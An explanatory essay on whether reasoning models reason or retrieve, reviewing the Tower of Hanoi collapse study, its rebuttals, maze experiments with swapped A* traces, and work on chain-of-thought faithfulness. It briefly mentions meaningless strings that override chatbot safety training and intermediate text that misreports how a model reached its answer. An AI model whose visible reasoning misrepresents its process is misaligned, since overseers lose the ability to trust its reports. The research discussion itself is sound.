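Shojaee and colleagues studied this with four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The researchers tested o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, and analysed 25 outputs from each model for every puzzle size. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began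 to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, they also wrote fewer intermediate tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He had Claude write most of the comment, and according to The Decoder, he later said it was a joke and contained many mistakes. But the point about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. The program is weaker evidence because it is a standard textbook exercise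 that a model could easily retrieve.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that small errors add up, so a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks. They also noted that an answer that long would hit the 64,000-token output limit.

Neither objection explains the failures at eight disks. That puzzle takes only 255 moves, as the AI critic Gary Marcus observes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. The answer needs about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 97% of the time.

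The position of the first error is more telling. With eight disks, it typically came after about 40 moves. If models made one mistake every 40 moves on average at every size, they would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude solved it almost every time. Mistakes therefore became more frequent as the puzzle grew, which one would not expect from a general method with occasional slips. Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of that puzzle, an explanation that fits Kambhampati's account well.

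The collapse point depends on how researchers run the model, though. When R1 always chose the most probable next token, it collapsed at four blocks in Blocksworld. With ordinary random sampling, it did not collapse until 30 blocks. Because the collapse point can shift this much, it is weak evidence of the limits of what a model has learned.

Tools also change the result. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini write and run Python, and it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. When o4-mini simulated the moves, its first method failed, so it chose another. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model with the same tool, produced an invalid solution. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the original test measured a lack of tools rather than a lack of reasoning. But o4-mini was using generate-and-test with a verifier it had written, so its success also supports Kambhampati's case for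 combining language models with external checks.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that Apple's results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He cited no new scores and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. A quirk that made models stop early would explain why they wrote fewer tokens on harder puzzles. Kambhampati thinks Apple found the inference horizon and that newer models have pushed it outwards unevenly.

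Newer models should score higher under either explanation, so their scores can't be used to choose between the two. A better test would be to train a model only on small versions of an unfamiliar puzzle and check whether its accuracy drops suddenly or gradually on larger ones.

### Can a new proof be retrieval?

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bubeck says that the model reasoned as a human would and did not use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. He points to the chain of thought OpenAI released, but according to Quanta, that document is a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model, so it is not a direct record of what the model wrote.

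Kambhampati acknowledges the achievement, telling Quanta, "We are in wondrous times." His working hypothesis is still that the models do approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

The model could have retrieved parts of the proof but not the whole, because nobody had written it before. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques, and much of their work is choosing the right ones and fitting them together. If "retrieval" includes doing that successfully on a problem experts had failed to solve, then calling it retrieval does little to distinguish it from reasoning.

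Luck is also an unconvincing explanation. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, a proof with 100 essential steps would succeed only 0.6% of the time. To produce a correct proof without an outside checker, a model must either be very reliable at each step or notice and repair its own mistakes. Kambhampati's 2024 position, that language models cannot check plans by themselves, gave little reason to expect either. His later account explains such proofs better, because training could have moved some of the checking into the model. The model would then have acquired part of the ability he used to say it lacked.

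The proof does not show that the model is reliable in general, because one success does not give a success rate, and mathematicians still had to check the result. Kambhampati could also use a retrieval account to make a risky prediction, for example that models will keep failing on problems that need a technique found nowhere in their training text. He would need some prediction of this kind, because otherwise every new success could be explained as retrieval.

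It is also unclear what sort of verifier could have trained a model to write research proofs. A program with an answer key cannot grade an argument in ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when the answers to their harder questions became too varied for fixed rules, so they had another language model compare each output with a reference answer. But an open problem has no reference answer, and OpenAI keeps the inner workings of its models secret. If a language model graded the proofs in training, "compiling the verifier signal" would mean learning from another model's judgement, without the guarantee of correctness that made verifiers so important to Kambhampati.

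## Do the tokens before the answer carry the reasoning?

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the verifier checked only the final answers, so the text before them did not have to make sense. Even so, it often reads like the work of someone who tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. If this text carries out a valid procedure that leads to the answer, "retrieval" poorly describes what the model does. Kambhampati therefore needs another explanation of why models do better when they write this text before answering.

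In their 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling intermediate tokens "thoughts". They criticize the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported, when its model wrote as if it had had a sudden insight. A person who says "aha" has usually just undergone some inner change, but when a language model writes it, they argue, only the text, now one token longer, carries over to the next step. They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers and that people can make sense of some passages. But the tokens need not mean anything to a reader, and where they seem to, the model may just be imitating similar passages in its training data.

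They suggest thinking of intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt:

Pr(correct given T + PA) > Pr(correct given T)

T is the task and PA, for "prompt augmentation", is the added text. The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task when it is given the added text as well as the task than when it is given the task alone. On this view, a reasoning model has learned which text to add for each task. The text could be gibberish to people, like the meaningless strings that can override a chatbot's safety training.

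Kambhampati and colleagues call this idea speculative, and the inequality is also consistent with the view they oppose. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 and first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282. Those lines satisfy the inequality because they make the right answer, 4,042, more likely, but they are also correct steps in the calculation. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to change what the text means and see whether the answers get worse.

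### Training on the wrong working

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes and A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each cell it reaches, A* adds two numbers, the steps taken from the start and the steps that would remain to the goal if there were no walls. A cell three steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, gets 3 + (4 + 2) = 9. The algorithm keeps a list of open cells. It repeatedly closes the one with the lowest total and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, stopping when it closes the goal. A record of the search lists every cell that A* opened or closed, with its coordinates and the two numbers.

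The group trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, so the models had never seen ordinary text. Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned to write the A* record for a maze and then the path. A checker replayed the records that the trained models wrote and rejected any that, for instance, entered a wall, closed a cell that was not open, or led to a different path from the one the model gave as its answer.

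One model was trained on loop-free mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. It solved 79.9% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct answers came with a valid record. Another model was trained on grids with randomly placed walls. It solved 56.2% of new grids, and 81.1% of its correct answers came with a valid record. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid record does not reliably predict a correct path, because if it did, every correct answer would have one.

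That standard is demanding because a single error makes a record invalid. A record of 2,500 tokens contains about 500 operations, so a model that made one error per thousand operations would produce valid records only 61% of the time. On familiar mazes, the first model followed A* very closely. But it solved none of the random-wall grids, where A* works just as well, and this is stronger evidence against the idea that it had learned A*.

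Another experiment comes close to testing for an inference horizon, which is hard to do on commercial models. The group trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* records had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. If the model made errors at a constant rate, the last figure should have been nearly 50%. Kambhampati's account predicts such a steep fall, but it may also have occurred because the model had never been trained on records that long, regardless of their content.

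The main experiment shuffled the A* records, so each maze kept its correct path but had the record of a different maze. The record still looked right but had nothing to do with the problem. The table gives the share of new mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Text before the path | Loop-free mazes (Wilson) | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
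| Loop-free | Correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct records | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped records | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet they did about as well as the others, and often much better. Their advantage on random walls appeared again in a second training run from a different random start. When the group swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The group infers that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

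They then trained the models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. The loop-free model with swapped records improved from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy on loop-free mazes, but its records remained invalid. The random-wall model with correct records improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, while the share of its correct answers with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Training on checked answers therefore made both models more accurate without improving their records, and made the random-wall model's records worse.

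This supports Kambhampati's claim that the improvement comes from the verifier's judgements, but it lends less support to his claim about retrieval. There are far too many mazes of this size for a model to store their solutions, so a model that solves 99.5% of new mazes after writing about a different maze must be finding the paths by a computation that does not appear in the text. The extra tokens may help because each gives the network a little more computation, regardless of its content. But the same model solved only 14.4% of the caves and 0.4% of the random-wall grids, so what it learned generalized little beyond its training mazes.

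### Does longer text mean more work?

DeepSeek took longer outputs as a sign of more thinking, although the training can reward length. Palod, Stechly and colleagues tested the connection in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), using a model trained on loop-free mazes. They gave it 100 grids with no walls, the easiest problems possible. It solved five, and on some of the others it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

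On new mazes of the familiar kind, the model's traces were longer for harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of the model's trace and that of the true A* trace, where 1 would mean that both lengths always put the mazes in the same order. On random-wall grids the correlation was 0.02. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is. But the model solved none of the random-wall grids, so the 0.02 correlation covers only failed attempts, and length did track difficulty on the kind of maze the model could solve. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of effort on unfamiliar problems, where a user would most want such a measure.

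### Do larger models behave the same way?

Valmeekam and colleagues compare their small transformers to the model organisms of biology, such as fruit flies, which researchers study because they can control them. The comparison works only if small and large models use the tokens before the answer in similar ways. They might not, because the small models have never been trained on ordinary language and start with no information about what "close" or "wall" means. Commercial models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which one step follows from another, so they might use the meaning of the words they generate.

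The group's follow-up suggests that this makes a difference. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* records written in structured English.

| Text before the path | Loop-free mazes (Wilson) | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct records | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
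| Swapped records | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with those from the small models. The model does still solve mazes after irrelevant text, but the meaning of the text mattered for this model, which reverses the central finding. It did better with correct records than with swapped ones on every kind of maze, by almost 23 points on long corridors, and it mostly did worse with swapped records than with none. With correct records, every correct answer on the long corridors also had a valid record. One fine-tuning experiment is not conclusive, especially as Qwen's earlier training may have included mazes, but this is the closest comparison with the small models, and it goes against the group's conclusion.

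Other evidence from pre-trained models better supports Kambhampati and colleagues' view. They describe a study in which Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) split questions into smaller ones whose answers a program could check. The study fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct final answers preceded by either correct or incorrect steps. The models trained on incorrect steps gave more correct final answers. Li and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a model improved after training on worked solutions full of wrong arithmetic. They compared it with the same model before this training, so correct arithmetic might have helped more.

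All of these experiments train a model to imitate text somebody else chose. A reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards writes its own text, and the training favours whatever text tends to come before correct answers. The model could learn to rely on the text's meaning if that helps. The experiments show that a model can benefit from meaningless text, but not that R1 or its successors write such text.

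### Readable, faithful or useful?

Much of the dispute mixes up three questions: whether people can read the text before the answer, whether it faithfully reports how the model reached its answer, and whether it affects the answer. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Kambhampati and colleagues point out that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and that its answers became less accurate when DeepSeek trained it to write more readable text. Bhambri and colleagues similarly found that training on R1's long, meandering traces gave the most accurate models, but people rated those traces as the least interpretable. Readable text can also mislead people. In another study from the group, those who saw the intermediate tokens or a summary of them were more inclined to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

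Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how text can be essential to an answer and still be a bad report of how the model got there. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word each time. Whatever that person needs to remember has to go on the board. But much of the work happens between words and never appears there, and the words may be a private code. A language model is in a similar position, because the text so far is the only thing that passes from one token's computation to the next. (Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute these from the text.)

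Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, which begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It works out each number from all the earlier ones. To get 42, it multiplies the first number by the fifth, the second by the fourth and so on, and adds the products (14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14). The program needs the earlier numbers, but nobody could learn the rule from that list alone. Another program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program even though a reader who didn't know the code couldn't use it.

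Levy and colleagues agree with Kambhampati that the text before the answer is not a faithful explanation. But he gives the impression that there is little behind the text, while they think it holds the state of a real computation. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and it does not explain the swapped records well. The models trained on those records learned to write text about unrelated mazes, which is unlikely to hold the state of a computation about the current maze. Levy and colleagues also suggest that pre-training on ordinary language may push models to use words in their usual senses. That would explain why Qwen3-8B did better with correct records while the small models did not.

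The evidence that particular steps affect the answer comes mainly from rerunning a model from points partway through a solution. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They collected one right and one wrong solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers from the two sets, counting only those reruns in the second set where the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different.

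Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the answers most. Sentences that did calculations changed them less, often because an earlier sentence had already made the calculation almost inevitable. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on course to answer 20. In its thirteenth sentence it switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. It got 19, pointed out the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found that 6 is 110 in binary, because the leading zero of 0110 does not count.

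This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the words are a meaningless aid. The prompt-augmentation view allows some added text to help more than other text, but it doesn't explain why the sentence that helps is the one a mathematician would pick out. The sentence also led to the calculation it described, so an observer could tell from the text what the model would do next, even if not how the network did the arithmetic.

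Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and their choice of problems favours large effects, because a sentence can change the answer most when the outcome is in doubt. They also cite earlier findings that one can delete or rewrite many sentences in a chain of thought with little effect on accuracy. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) goes further, suggesting that models often construct their reasoning around an answer they already have. The models it tested relied much more on the final answer in a prompt than on the steps leading to it. But the prompt also supplied those steps, so the result is weak evidence about text that a model writes while it is still looking for an answer.

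A few sentences probably steer a solution, and many of the rest do little. Kambhampati and colleagues can accept that, since they object only to treating the tokens as an explanation for users, not to research into how the tokens help the model. But if the helpful sentences are plans and corrections that the model then acts on, accepting this weakens their objection, because part of the procedure is in the text and a reader can follow it.

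For the same reason, reading a model's intermediate tokens may turn up useful warnings of dangerous behaviour, but harmless-looking text doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have an outside party check the solution itself.

### Checking the text as the model writes it

Kambhampati has also co-written a paper on a system that checks intermediate tokens. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) extends LLM-Modulo from finished answers to partial ones. While the model is still writing, the system picks out each claim that a program can test, such as a move in a maze. If the move goes through a wall, the system adds a correction to the model's text and lets it continue from there.

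In the first version, the prompt told the model to write its moves in a fixed format, with examples. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 88.5% of 1,500 maze questions correctly alone and 98.7% with the system, which used about 26% more tokens. On questions about the relative positions of objects, its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 86.1%. Generating whole answers and checking them at the end gave only 89.2% on the mazes and used more than four times as many tokens as the model alone. But the judge in that comparison was another language model, not a program with access to the maze, so some of the system's advantage probably came from having a better verifier. The more structured prompt may have helped too.

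Kambhampati could reconcile these results with his position by pointing to the fixed format. He and his colleagues already make an exception for tool calls, the commands a model sends to other programs, because those programs have to parse them. A model that must write its moves in a set form is also producing text for use outside the model. Its moves would then have a meaning because the prompt required one, and ordinary intermediate tokens could still lack it.

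That defence explains why the moves are readable, but not why correcting them improves the answers. The knowledge in each correction came from the verifier, as Kambhampati has recommended since 2024, and the correction could be described as a particularly good prompt augmentation. But the system can find an error only if the text describes a path through the given maze, and the correction can help only if the model then uses it. A proof in a later version of the paper relies on this too, since it assumes that corrections repair real errors at least as often as the model would recover unaided. If the same system had been applied to the small transformers trained on swapped records, it would have found errors almost from the first line, and correcting them would have had no clear connection with the path.

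The first version of the same paper also describes a second method, which stopped the model once it had proposed the same answer twice in a row. This cut tokens on the maze questions by 32% and left accuracy unchanged. About a third of the text therefore made no difference to the score, as Kambhampati would expect. But the method had to rely on the answers stated in the model's text to decide when to stop.
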